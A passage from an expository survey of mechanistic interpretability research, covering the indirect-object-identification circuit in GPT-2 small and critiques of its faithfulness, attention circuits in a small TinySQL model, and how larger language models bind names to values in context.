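GPT-2 small's induction heads get their keys from previous-token heads, as in the label-matching circuit. Wang and colleagues also looked for the Q-composition variant that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports in GPT-2, but found no head with a significant effect on the induction heads' queries in this task.

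### The same puzzle with six names

To test how much of this machinery the task requires, Adhikari trained tiny attention-only models on a symbolic version with no ordinary words. Each sequence consists of a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, a second marker and the answer, which is the name that appears only once. For example, "Mary John John" should lead to "Mary", and "Mary John Mary" to "John".

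A single layer with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. It attended equally to both and copied both. With two heads in the same layer, accuracy was 100%. The first head attended to the two opening names, and its output pointed mainly in the direction "right name plus wrong name". The second head's output pointed mainly in the direction "right name minus wrong name". In the sum, the wrong name cancels out:

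$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \cdot \text{right}.$$

The division is not perfectly clean, since the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

On average, the second head puts about half of its attention on the third name and the rest on the opening name that isn't repeated. This pattern can't hold for every pair of names, because in a single layer the score between the final marker and an opening name does not depend on the third name. For a given pair, the ratio of the head's attention on the first place to its attention on the second is therefore the same whichever name is repeated. A ranking of the names would explain the averages. Suppose the head attends to the higher-ranked of the two names, and to its later occurrence if that name appears twice. When the head attends to the third place, the higher-ranked name is the repeated one,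 so the answer is the other name. When it attends to either of the first two places, the higher-ranked name is the answer. The two-head toy model in the last section used its preference lists in a similar way.

A model with two layers and one head in each also solved the task. Accuracy fell by about 100% when Adhikari removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries, by 93% when he removed its contribution to the values, and by 27% when he removed its contribution to the keys. The model depends heavily on Q-composition, as does the circuit in GPT-2 small, but nothing suggests that the two work in the same way.

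Adhikari's model uses two heads instead of 26, and Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be needlessly complex because those models have many other tasks. But the symbolic version also removes most of the difficulty. It has no MLPs, layer normalisation or varying sentence structures. The repeated name is always third, so a network could solve the task without comparing names, by copying the first two places and subtracting the third. Without position embeddings, the two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy.

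The task also uses only six names, which give 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60. The perfect score shows that two heads can represent the solution, but not that they would handle a new pair of names. Adhikari lists sequence length, extra clauses and changing syntax among the factors the experiments leave out, and GPT-2 small has to handle all three.

### Does the circuit behave like the model?

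Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%, meaning its average logit difference was 87% of the full model's.

The researchers also reported that the circuit failed a test of completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should do the same damage to the circuit alone as to the full model. This held for random sets and whole classes of heads, but an automated search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference between the names. The backup heads show how this can happen. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the full model, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The MLPs are another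 gap, because the circuit leaves them all switched on.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, object that the 87% depends on how one measures it. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced only the connections that were not part of the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. A score that high means that the circuit separates the names more sharply than the model does, so it is not a success. Taking replacement values from a single sentence instead of an average lowered the score, and so did ignoring the positions where each head should act. Averaging the percentages for individual sentences gave a much higher figure than dividing one average by another.

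The scores also varied widely between sentences, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. An average can look good because sentences that score too high offset others that score too low.

The docstring circuit has the same problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) took the prompts that the full model gets right and checked how often the eight-head circuit gives the same answer. It agreed on 77% of those prompts when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, but on only 47% when they used outputs from another prompt instead.

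Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they do not conclude that one kind is correct. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including that a name should come next, so the circuit being tested only has to choose between names. If the activations were replaced with zeros, the circuit would also have to predict that a name comes next.

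Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection counts as part of a model's circuit can depend on the test. They use a tiny transformer compiled from a RASP program, so its algorithm is known exactly. One of its connections carries only position information. Replacing that connection's values with zeros breaks the model, but replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search methods.

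### Other sentences

The choice of prompts matters too. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on sentences that mention the right name two or three times, where dropping repeated names should fail:

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
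| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The figures are again logit differences. The full model becomes less certain, as expected, but the circuit doesn't. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation. The test keeps the real outputs of the circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second mention of the wrong name and replaces their outputs everywhere else with averages, so the circuit can suppress only that name. In the full model, one inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names.

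Their other result is more favourable to the original work. The new circuits they found on the altered sentences contained every head of the old circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. The additional connections came from other words in the sentence. So the heads seem to do much the same work on these sentences, and the weak point of the original work is its claim that they need information from only a few positions.

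Automatically discovered circuits are less helpful here. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for IOI circuits found on one type of sentence and tested on others. A circuit found on sentences that open with the right name scored −0.12 on that type and 0.20 on sentences that open with the wrong one. When a circuit does this badly on its own prompts, we can learn little about the model from its score on other prompts.

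### Stricter tests of all three circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied the same three tests to the two circuits and to an induction circuit from a small model. The first tests whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often, the second whether removing the circuit leaves a network whose performance is unrelated to the full model's, and the third whether every connection in the circuit matters.

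| Circuit | Equal performance | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These standards are deliberately strict, but two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. They also found that the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random subnetworks containing 30% of the model, and that the IOI circuit was more faithful than random ones containing 90%. So all three circuits capture something real about their models. The induction circuit did best, but it also has the simplest task and is in a much smaller network than the IOI circuit.

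The IOI circuit also did poorly under causal scrubbing, the test on which the textbook induction circuit recovered 35% of the loss. One of the IOI circuit's discoverers found that it kept about 50% of the original logit difference when the MLPs were free to act on every path, and 22% when only direct links between its heads remained. Recovered loss and logit difference are different scales, so these figures can't be used to rank the two circuits.

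### Explaining the mistakes

A circuit can also reproduce a model's right answers but not its wrong ones. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of the 100,000 sentences that Zhang and colleagues generated. With average replacements, the IOI circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. On the model's other errors, the circuit gave the correct name. For the docstring circuit, the figures were 77% and 36%. The model makes so few errors in the IOI task that failing to reproduce most of them hardly affects a circuit's average score.

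Zhang and colleagues show that many of these errors have a traceable cause. They added 63 outputs to the circuit, each from one head at one position, and tested it on new sentences. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised this share to at most 41%.

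The object in the sentence, which the original account leaves out, was part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues took 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced but the original did not, and changed what the added heads read at the object to what they would have read if it had been a snack instead of, for example, a bone. The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases. Much of this effect came through the known inhibition heads, whose altered signal was enough to make the original circuit choose the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases. The known heads therefore seem to have the roles that Wang and colleagues gave them, but they respond to more of the sentence than the simple procedure requires.

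### Other training runs

The IOI circuit also describes one particular network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The researchers ran pairs of sentences with different answers and copied the outputs of a few heads at the last word from one run into the other. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the other sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and the other five models needed two each.

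These numbers are much smaller than 26 because the test covers only the last step, where the answer reaches the output. They also depend on the threshold. At 95%, the five models no longer agreed, with some needing two heads and others three. One model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training.

Small samples are another source of error. He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of measuring candidate sets on a batch of prompts and reporting whether any set clears the threshold. When the best set's true value was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice gave a false positive 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. They instead use a sequential test that keeps drawing new prompts until the evidence is strong enough. It produced no false positives of this kind in 3,600 trials on these models.

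## How a two-layer model copies column and table names into SQL

SQL is the standard language for requesting data from databases. A query lists the wanted columns after `SELECT` and the table after `FROM`. To turn an English request into SQL, a model has to work out which columns the request means and write their names. Such requests are close to how people ask for attributes in practice. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of them and trained several models on it, including one with two layers.

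### One request and its answer

Each example has three parts. In this one, bold type marks every name that the answer needs:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | show me the **type** and **date** from the **orders** table |
| Table definition | CREATE TABLE **orders** ( **type** CHAR, **date** INT ) |
| Correct SQL | SELECT **type**, **date** FROM **orders** |

The instruction serves as the query. The answer leaves out the data types "CHAR" and "INT". Unlike the Mara prompt, this one contains no values. The model writes only the attribute names, and a database would then fetch the values.

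Most examples are longer. A table has 2 to 12 columns, and the instruction names anywhere from one to all of them. If every number is equally likely, the average table has seven columns and the average instruction names four. The names come from pools of 300 column names and 200 table names, and the instructions follow 50 templates. In the paper's examples, the SQL lists the columns in the same order as the instruction, which often differs from their order in the table.

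The dataset has five levels. Level 1 contains requests like the one above, level 2 adds sorting, and level 3 adds functions such as counts and averages. Levels 4 and 5 add filters and second tables. The first three levels come in two versions. The first version uses the exact names from the table definition in the instruction. The second replaces 80% of the table names and 50% of the column names with synonyms, so that a request for "date of birth" from "refinement options" refers to the column `birthday` in the table `search_filters`.

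Harrasse and colleagues started from three pretrained models and gave each one pass through 76,500 examples of a given kind. The small model, TinyStories-33M, has 33 million parameters and two layers with 16 heads each. The table shows how often the whole SQL statement was exactly right:

| Level and version | Small model (33 million) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
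| 1, exact names | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 1, synonyms | 93.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 2, exact names | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2, synonyms | 92.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 3, exact names | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 3, synonyms | 85.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

At level 1, the small model makes almost six times as many mistakes with synonyms as with exact names. It may be worse at matching them, or it may simply know fewer of them. (Another table in the paper, from a check on whether the models kept their general abilities, gives the small model only 63% at level 3, without explaining the difference.)

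### Which copy of the name does the model use?

When the instruction uses exact names, the model could copy each name from the instruction or from the table definition. To find out which it used, Harrasse and colleagues put conflicting names in the two places. The small model took the table name from the definition but the column names from the instruction. In the first version of *TinySQL*, Quirke, Neo and colleagues (2025) say that it did this consistently, though neither version gives figures.

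Suppose the instruction still names the columns "type" and "date" and the table "orders", but the definition is `CREATE TABLE links ( price CHAR, size INT )`. A model that copies column names from the instruction and the table name from the definition writes `SELECT type, date FROM links`, even though `links` has neither column.

Copying the table name from the definition and the column names from the instruction makes the task easier. In the definition, the table name always comes right after `CREATE TABLE`, while its place in the instruction depends on the template. The instruction contains only the requested columns, already in the right order, while the definition mixes them with others. So when the instruction uses the exact column names, the model can copy the list without looking up any columns.

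Copying from the instruction gives the wrong name when the instruction uses a synonym, such as "earnings" for a column called `salary`. This shortcut works only when the instruction uses the actual name of every requested column. With half the names replaced, that happens in about 17% of requests, far below the small model's 93% at level 1.

A model trained on synonyms could still write the right column name without reading it in the table definition. The pool of 300 columns is fixed, so the model could memorise that "date of birth" means `birthday`. A corruption test on the synonym models would show whether they do this, but both versions of the paper report the test only for models trained on exact names.

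Quirke and colleagues also found that their models used line breaks as a shortcut when handling column names. The researchers had added the line breaks to make the SQL easier to read, but removed them because the models did badly on statements with a different layout.

### Scoring every connection at once

To find the parts that matter, Harrasse and colleagues used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every edge, which this method replaces with an estimate. If $e$ is what an edge carries on the original prompt and $e'$ is what it carries after one name changes, the estimated effect is

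$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e L,$$

where $L$ measures the model's preference for the correct name. The gradient $\nabla_e L$ gives the effect of a tiny change in $e$, and the formula assumes that a large change has a proportional effect. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges.

The linear assumption can fail for a head with sharp attention. In the hand-built circuit with $\beta = 10$, erasing the mark "city" at "Oslo" cuts the attention on "Oslo" from 99.95% to 9%. The linear estimate predicts a drop of less than half a percentage point, because at 99.95% a tiny change in the score barely changes the attention. Edge attribution patching could therefore miss the matching step of a good induction head.

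The researchers changed one kind of name at a time, such as the column name in the instruction or the table name in the definition. For each kind, they ran 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs and took the ten strongest edges from every batch. At levels 1 and 2 they kept only edges that appeared in all the batches, and at level 3 those that appeared in at least 80%. They then set the output of every head not connected to these edges to zero. The table gives the results for small models trained on synonyms, with heads numbered from 0:

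| Trained on | Tested on | Heads kept in layer 1 | Heads kept in layer 2 | Accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 85% | 55% |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 14 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 15 | 98% | 83% |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 15 | 75% | 58% |
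| Level 3 | Level 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 11, 13, 14 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 15 | 78% | 67% |

The chosen heads scored higher than random sets of similar size in every row, so the method finds heads that matter. But these circuits keep about half of the model's 32 heads, and the random sets also scored surprisingly well. The paper does not precisely define this accuracy measure. If it gives partial credit for correct keywords, which are the same in many statements, that would help explain the high random scores.

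In the larger models, the strongest edges often connected MLPs, and keeping only the selected heads gave 5–10% accuracy. The researchers therefore kept every layer that contained a selected head. Keeping 14 of Qwen's 24 layers gave 72% accuracy and keeping 14 of Llama's 16 gave 82%, but these selections are too coarse to call circuits.

For Qwen, they also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer. In one example, the SQL keyword `COUNT` was the top prediction by layer 16, while the table name `orders` ranked 166th after layer 23 and first only after layer 24. Table and column names appeared last in all three examples they examined in detail. This resembles the docstring circuit, where heads near the end of the model copy the name, but a model may locate a name well before the logit lens can detect it.

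### A second list of heads

The other method relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features,

$$x \approx \sum_f z_f\, d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and most of the strengths $z_f$ are zero. Harrasse and colleagues allowed 16 active features at a time, in the hope that each would correspond to something recognisable. They added features in order of rank until the model's output was close to the original, then kept the heads and MLP neurons that contributed most to those features.

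For the model trained and tested on level 1, this method selected heads 1, 3, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15 in layer 1 and all of that layer's MLP neurons, and recovered 81% accuracy. For the model trained on level 3, it recovered 86% accuracy on level 1, 81% on level 2 and 88% on level 3. It selected heads 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15 on levels 1 and 3, and the same heads except 9 on level 2.

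Harrasse and colleagues take the overlap between the two methods as evidence that both find real structure. With only 16 heads in a layer, however, two long lists will share many heads by chance. If one list has $a$ heads and the other has $b$, the expected overlap is $ab/16$:

| Trained on | Tested on | Heads from edge patching | Heads from autoencoders | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
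| Level 1 | Level 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Level 3 | Level 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 |

These counts cover layer 1. The lists share 26 heads in total, against about 24 expected by chance, and only the first row stands out. Harrasse and colleagues are more cautious on their conference poster than in the paper. They put the agreement between methods at about 60% and conclude that the circuits are not unique.

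The results for layer 2 are harder to interpret because they are inconsistent. The autoencoder results list no heads there, yet the paper also reports overlaps of 50–63% between the two methods in that layer. If layer 2's heads were inactive, the model would be copying names with a single attention layer, and an explanation based on induction heads would be wrong. These results cannot establish whether the heads are inactive.

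### The same heads for tables and columns

The researchers also used autoencoders to identify the four most active heads in each layer when the model writes a name. Quirke and colleagues list the heads for column names, and Harrasse and colleagues list those for table names. On prompts with exact names, the two lists were identical for the models trained on levels 2 and 3, with heads 1, 8, 10 and 14 in layer 1. For the level 1 model, the lists matched in layer 1 and shared three of four heads in layer 2. On prompts with synonyms, the lists shared six of eight heads for each of the three models. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the model selects both kinds of name in a similar way, or that the heads serve several functions.

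The lists rank heads by the size of their output, so a head may appear on all of them, regardless of its function, just because it always writes large vectors. Head 10 in layer 1, for example, is on every list, but edge attribution patching selected it in only one of the four tests. All these models also started from the same pretrained network, so their shared heads are weaker evidence of a common solution than similar heads in independently trained models would be.

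### From important heads to an algorithm

Harrasse and colleagues also tried replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros, but they left these results out of their main findings because random circuits of the same size did about as well. The circuits seemed much smaller with this method. Four heads in layer 1 recovered 94% accuracy for the level 1 model, and head 11 alone recovered 99% for the level 3 model tested on level 2. A single first-layer head could hardly pick out several names in turn, so the averages or the scoring probably meant that the test involved little copying.

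Activation patching gave no clearer results. Quirke and colleagues used three-column tables with single-token names. Some prompts asked for only the first, second or third column, and others tested the second name in a two-column request. These prompts could have shown whether the model finds a column by its place in the table, but the important heads varied greatly even between prompts of the same type, and the researchers reported no consistent pattern by position.

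Some of that variation may be real. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence in the name-picking task from the last section. The circuits fell into clusters that used different signals to identify the right name. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, and in a Pythia model on smaller changes in wording. If the small SQL model behaves similarly, it could use several mechanisms across its 50 instruction templates, and an average would describe none of them well.

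Even a reliable list of heads would not explain how the model copies a name. In the docstring study, Heimersheim and Janiak described where each head attends and what it writes. *TinySQL* does not describe this for its model, so its results do not establish which heads, if any, are previous-token or induction heads. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the algorithm.

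The paper also doesn't measure the effect of column count, since every accuracy it reports combines tables of 2 to 12 columns. This could hide a large difference. If the model gets each name right 98.5% of the time, independently of the others, a statement with one column and one table name would be right 97% of the time, and one with twelve columns and one table name 82%. With the mix of sizes in the dataset, the average would be about 93%, which is the small model's score on level 1 with synonyms. Sorting the 10,000 test examples by the number of columns in the table, and then by the number requested, would show whether accuracy falls this way.

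### A hypothesis for several columns

The following account is a hypothesis. It fits the corruption test, but that test also inspired it, so the fit is not independent evidence.

Take the instruction "show me the type, date and size from the orders table", and suppose the model has already written `SELECT type,`. If every name is one token, two layers could find the next column like this:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head copies "type" onto the comma that the model has just written.
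2. Also in layer 1, a second head attends two places back. In the instruction, it copies "type" onto "date", skipping the comma between them.
3. In layer 2, an induction head at the new comma looks for a token with "type" two places before it. It finds "date" and copies it to the output.

After the next comma, the same heads find "size", because "and" is also one token. The model can decide whether to write a comma by checking what follows the latest column in the instruction. If a comma or "and" follows, another column is coming. Otherwise, the model should write `FROM`. After `FROM`, an induction head can find the token that follows `TABLE` in the definition. The first column needs a separate rule, since there is no earlier column to search from.

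In this account, extra columns do not require extra heads, because each comma forms its own query. However, the comma after `type CHAR` in the definition also comes two places after "type", so it draws some of the attention unless the head gives more weight to names. Level 2 requests can also repeat a column, as in a request for "category" and "value" sorted by "value". "Value" then has two different continuations, and the model would need more context to choose between them.

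When a column name is replaced by a synonym, the MLP in layer 1 could translate "date of birth" into `birthday` before layer 2 copies it. That would be consistent with the many layer 1 neurons in the autoencoder circuits. It would also mean that the model still does not use the column names in the definition.

The docstring study suggests testing the main idea by giving the model the same three-column instruction but starting its answer with `SELECT date,`. A model that uses matching would write "size", the column after "date" in the instruction. A model that counts would repeat "date", the second column in the instruction, and one that picks the earliest unused column would write "type". If the model uses matching, ablating the head that looks two places back should also hurt its predictions of the second and later columns more than its predictions of the first column or the table name.

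No later study seems to have analyzed the internals of the TinySQL models further. The closest work is *AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examines attention in larger, pretrained models. Song, Liu and colleagues gave the models a question, a database description and a list of columns, and told them to copy one relevant column. Before the model wrote anything, they measured how much attention a single head gave each column at the last token of the prompt. They had chosen the head using 400 examples from one dataset.

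In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with no extra training, this ranking scored 92%, 80% and 68% on three standard datasets, where 100% means that every relevant column ranks above every irrelevant one. The best separate ranking models in the comparison scored 90%, 72% and 63%. Only a few heads ranked the columns well, and averaging several heads did not consistently improve the scores. This suggests that a few heads are largely responsible for finding the right column, although a head's attention to a column does not prove that the head causes the model to write it.

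## How larger language models find the value that belongs to an entity

Even a two-layer SQL model resisted a full explanation, and models with billions of parameters have far more heads to trace. Researchers who study lookup in large models therefore rely mostly on interventions such as activation patching. Their prompts usually list several people or boxes with one value each, and the query names one of them. The name then does the job that the label "city" does in the Mara prompt. (Many of these papers call the value an "attribute".)

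### Reading the request before searching the context

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested whether a model works out what a question asks for before it looks for the answer. Take two prompts. The first tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. The second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The researchers save the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt after some layer, and insert it at the last token of the second. The rest of the second prompt stays as it was, including its question. There are three likely answers:

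- "Bob", if the patch makes no difference.
- "Valencia", if the vector already contains the first prompt's answer.
- "Paris", if the vector contains the first prompt's request but not yet its answer.

In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 mostly produced the first prompt's answer. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. The hand-built circuit for a prompt that ends in "query city answer" works in the same order, first bringing "city" to the last position and then searching for it.

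The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks, including questions about stories, translation, variables in code and repeated random strings. In 106 pairs of a model and a task, the model did the task well enough to test. In 98 of those pairs, the combined answer got at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer, at the best layer. Request patching also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with it after, so the vector doesn't depend on one arrangement of the text. The main exception was the repeated random strings, on which request patching failed in large models.

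Variengien and Winsor added a misleading instruction that led Pythia-12b to name the wrong city, which cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Inserting the request from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5% despite the instruction.

The two stages are clearly separated at the level of whole layers, but the heads that do the retrieval vary with the content. In Pythia-2.8b, for example, one head helped to retrieve the city when it was Cusco but did little for other cities. Request patching does not show what form the request takes. The vector could contain a description, such as "the city", or a pointer to a place in the text.

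### Tags that tie a value to a name

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied what the model stores at the names and values themselves. A prompt in their main task might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. The model has to find "Thailand" in the prompt and recall "Bangkok" from its weights.

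The first step was to replace everything that LLaMA-30b had stored at the name of one country, in all layers, with what it had stored at the corresponding country name in another prompt. Suppose the original prompt begins with Alice, who lives in the capital of France, and the other begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. After the replacement, the model answers "Rome" when asked about Alice.

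The plain label-matching circuit would fail this test because it would have marked "Italy" with "Carol", so a search for "Alice" would find nothing. The value must carry something that the first pairs in both prompts have in common. Feng and Steinhardt call it a binding ID, an internal tag that a name shares with its value. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the value that has the same tag as her name.

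They propose that the model simply adds the tag to the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is the name, $a$ is the value and $k$ is the number of the pair, so $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two halves of the tag. Averaging over 500 samples gives the difference between the first pair's tag and the second's. Adding this difference to one token and subtracting it from the other swaps their tags but leaves their content alone. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

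| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the two countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the two names | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The most convincing result comes from making both swaps at once, because each swap alone breaks the lookup but together they cancel out, as the theory predicts.

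Tags measured on one sentence pattern also work on others. In a test with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the researchers erased the tags and added replacements. Tags from the same task gave 88% accuracy, tags from prompts that list all the names before all the countries gave 87%, and tags from sentences about favourite foods gave 80%. Swapping tags worked more reliably in the larger models they tested. The tags also form a continuous space in which mixtures of tags work as tags too, but the model confuses two that are close together.

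Binding IDs are common but not universal. Feng and Steinhardt found that when a prompt defined multiple-choice options, such as "A: Negative", a 13-billion-parameter model stored the letter directly at the end of the option's text. This is much closer to how the label-matching circuit works.

### A scale from first to last

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that the tags record order rather than being arbitrary. Their prompts listed seven items in seven boxes, starting with text such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the".

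Dai and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts, collected the vectors at the box's letter in each query, and looked for the directions in which these vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes were ordered from first to last along the main direction, regardless of their letters. Dai and colleagues call this information an ordering ID.

They then shifted the vector for the first box along this direction. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to the third item, "map". In another prompt, the second and third steps gave the same item, and the fourth skipped one. One would expect this unevenness if each place in the list covers a range on a continuous scale.

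The scale tracks the order of the boxes rather than their token positions. Adding words at the start of the prompt, which moves every box to a later position without changing the order, hardly affected the scale. In a second test, the researchers repeated a fixed sentence so that boxes with different places in the list fell at the same token position, and the scale still separated them.

The direction also appeared in texts that mentioned boxes and objects without putting one inside the other. It therefore mainly encodes order, which the model can use for binding. Dai and colleagues examined only the query, so their results don't show how the model assigns the order or which heads read it.

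### A pointer circuit with 72 heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did trace a circuit for the box task. It has 72 heads in the original Llama model with 7 billion parameters:

| Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Earlier mention of the box | Gather information from that part of the list |
| 20 | The box's letter in the query | Bring in the position of the right item |
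| 7 | Last token | Receive this position from the query |
| 40 | Last token | Attend to the item and copy it |

This circuit scored 66%, the same as the full model, when the other heads' outputs were replaced by averages. Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero.

To see what the middle groups pass on, the researchers patched the groups' outputs from one prompt into another. For example, the first prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in boxes A, B and C, with a question about box C. The second puts a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z, with a question about box X. If the heads carry the item itself, the patched model should answer "computer". If they carry its position, the model should answer "cross", the third item in the second prompt. The researchers tested separately for heads that carry the box's letter. Around 70% of the heads in each of the two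 middle groups carried position, while the last group carried the item.

This is a pointer circuit, and the word order in these prompts favours one. The item comes before its box, and a token cannot attend to later ones, so the model cannot mark "coffee" with "Z" as it marks "Oslo" with "city". The last group of heads attends to the item directly, although the model could instead copy "coffee" onto "Z" and fetch it from there. The researchers chose this order so that the model could not find the answer by matching a long stretch of text, a method that suits induction heads.

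Prakash and colleagues were less sure what "position" meant. When they added filler at the start or end of the first prompt, or between an item and its box, the patched model still chose the item with the same place in the list 34–38% of the time. When they deliberately predicted the wrong box as a comparison, the prediction matched 16% of the time, close to the 14% expected by chance. An extra item at the front of the list interfered more than filler did. They suggest that the model counts pairs, but these accuracies are too low for position to explain everything.

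Training on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. The original 72 heads kept their roles and reached 72–73% in the retrained models, which also used additional heads.

### Two lookups in a row

The pointer also appears in much larger models. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used short stories with two characters. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds.

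The researchers call this mechanism a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. The earlier copy is an address, stored next to information the model may need later, and the later copy is a pointer to it. The pointer forms an attention query and the address forms a key. When they match, attention copies the stored information to the pointer's position.

Llama 3 70B finds the value with two lookbacks. By about layer 38, the position of "beer" holds an address, which records that the drink's character and container each come first in their order. The last token gets the same information from the question, and the model matches it to the address at "beer". This first lookback retrieves only the drink's own place in the order. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses that place to retrieve the word "beer".

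One experiment separates the two steps. The original story leads to the answer "coffee", the second drink. A changed story introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order, with new drinks, and leads to "tea", the first drink. Patching the last token's vector from the changed story into the original gives "tea" after layer 56, but "beer", the first drink in the original story, between layers 34 and 52. Neither story leads to "beer" on its own, so the vector patched at those layers must contain a reference to the first drink rather than "tea" itself.

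The study found the same pattern in a model with 405 billion parameters. But with only two items of each kind, the only possible positions are "first" and "second".

Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a lookback differs fundamentally from an induction head because it copies the reference to both places, but that seems too strong. In the hand-built induction circuit, the final "city" acts as the pointer, the mark at "Oslo" as the address and "Oslo" itself as the stored information. The circuit needs no second copy when the query ends in the label, but it does when other words follow the label. The more important difference is that the large model matches places in an order, while the small circuit matches words.

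### Three mechanisms that can disagree

By 2025, most of the evidence pointed to retrieval by order. But the clearest results came from prompts with two or three pairs, and experiments with seven explained the models' answers less well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 and found that order is only part of the answer. They distinguish three kinds of information that a model can carry to the last token:

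- Positional: the place of the relevant group in the list, such as "second".
- Lexical: the word in the query, such as "Ann", which the model can match with the group that contains it.
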